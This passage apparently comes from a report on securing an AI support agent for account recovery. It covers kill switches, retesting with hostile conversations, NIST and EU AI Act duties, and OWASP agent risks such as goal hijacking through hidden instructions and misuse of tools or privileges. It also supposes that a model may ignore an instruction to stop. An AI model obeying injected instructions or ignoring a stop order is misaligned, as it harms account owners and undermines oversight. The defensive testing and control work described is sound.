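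The service needs a switch that makes the account system reject every change the agent requests. Instructing the model to stop is not enough, because the model can fail to follow the instruction. The switch should also cancel unused reset links and proofs. While the switch is on, the agent can still explain how recovery works, and owners can still use the ordinary recovery pages.

The engineer on duty must be able to use the switch without waiting for a meeting. An alarm for an event that should never happen can also trigger the switch automatically. Attackers might set off such an alarm to keep account owners locked out, which is one reason to keep the other recovery pages open and help-desk workers available.

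A switch that turns off only the agent won't stop an attack through another page that uses the same faulty check. A second switch should therefore block a particular action, such as resetting passwords by email, however it is requested. The team should practise using both switches, because an untested one may not work.

### When to test again

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or an update from the model's supplier | The full set of hostile and ordinary conversations |
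| New instructions or reference documents for the model | The same conversations, plus new ones about whatever changed |
| A new tool, or a new field in an old one | The access graph, the gate tests for that action and conversations that could lead to it |
| New code or rules in the gate or account system | All the gate tests |
| A new recovery method, partner or verification service | The access graph, and attempts to obtain proofs without evidence |
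| No change for several months | New hostile conversations, since attackers will have learned new methods |

A clean result for one model is weak evidence about its successor, so all 300 runs must be repeated when the model changes. If the supplier allows it, the service should stay on a fixed version of the model until the new version has passed.

### Duties under the NIST guidelines

Section 3.8 of SP 800-63-4, which like the rest of the guidelines binds only US federal agencies, requires organisations to document and disclose their uses of AI, assess privacy risks, and share information about training and test results. Organisations must also tell those who use their technology how often they update its models, which helps a buyer decide when to test again. But section 3.8 does not itself require any tests, so an organisation that had never tried a hostile conversation with its support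 agent would have no results from one to share. Other parts of the guidelines set tests and limits for face matching and forged media, but none of those measures whether an agent can change an account without proof.

Temoshok and colleagues also set broader duties that apply to a support agent. Organisations must run a documented programme of continuous evaluation and regularly assess their security measures against the latest threats. They must have staff who can override an algorithm's decision in a dispute, and must check that attackers can't exploit the dispute process itself. They must arrange for their security and fraud teams to exchange information, since a wave of stolen payments may be the first sign of a weakness in account recovery.

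The choice of metrics is only a recommendation, as is the use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Its entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Software that only compares Ines's selfie with her licence photograph is therefore not high-risk under that entry, though data protection law still covers her face data.

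The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept this exclusion, amending other annexes but not Annex III. It also adds a list of the biometric systems that outside assessors may apply to assess. The list covers remote identification, categorisation of people and emotion recognition, but not one-to-one verification. For systems that Annex III covers, the main duties now apply from 2 December 2027.

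The words "sole purpose" make the exclusion narrow. Comparing Ines's face with all enrolled faces is not verification, but it may still fall outside the entry, because the Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and Ines is taking the picture herself. Software that analysed her face for fear, to detect coercion, would probably count as emotion recognition, which has its own entry.

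Connecting the face check to other software can also change its risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI components, including linked agents, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Annex III lists deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits as a high-risk use, but not account recovery itself. If a public authority built both jobs into one chain of agents, it might have to treat the whole chain as high-risk. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself avoid this. The Commission issued the draft for consultation in May 2026, so the final version may differ.

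Some duties apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Providers must design a support agent so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a note from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the amendments did not postpone this duty. Providers and the organisations that use their systems must also take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI.

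A service may need sensitive data about its test subjects to find out whether a face matcher fails some ethnic groups more often than others. The European Union's amendments have extended the legal basis for using such data to AI systems outside the high-risk class, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. The amendments don't require a service to run the test.

### Advice on securing agents

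NIST has no binding rules for AI agents, but it has published documents that a service can use to plan its tests. In August 2025, it proposed security controls for AI systems, with separate sets for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, it asked the public for information on how to secure agents, and in February it published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorization.

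OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, lists the ten main risks for applications built on agents. Four correspond closely to the tests described here.

| OWASP risk | Meaning | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do | Conversations and documents that contain hidden instructions |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Direct calls to the gate with faulty proofs |
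| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it has inherited | Attempts to use the agent's credentials outside the open case |
| Supply-chain weaknesses | An outside tool or component is compromised | A review and new tests whenever a tool changes |

The short definitions draw on TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. These four categories from OWASP's voluntary list describe ways agents go wrong, so none of them quite fits a bug like Instagram's, where the system didn't compare addresses. Tool misuse comes closest, since the agent had more power than it needed, but a team that tested for it only by talking to the agent could still have missed the bug.
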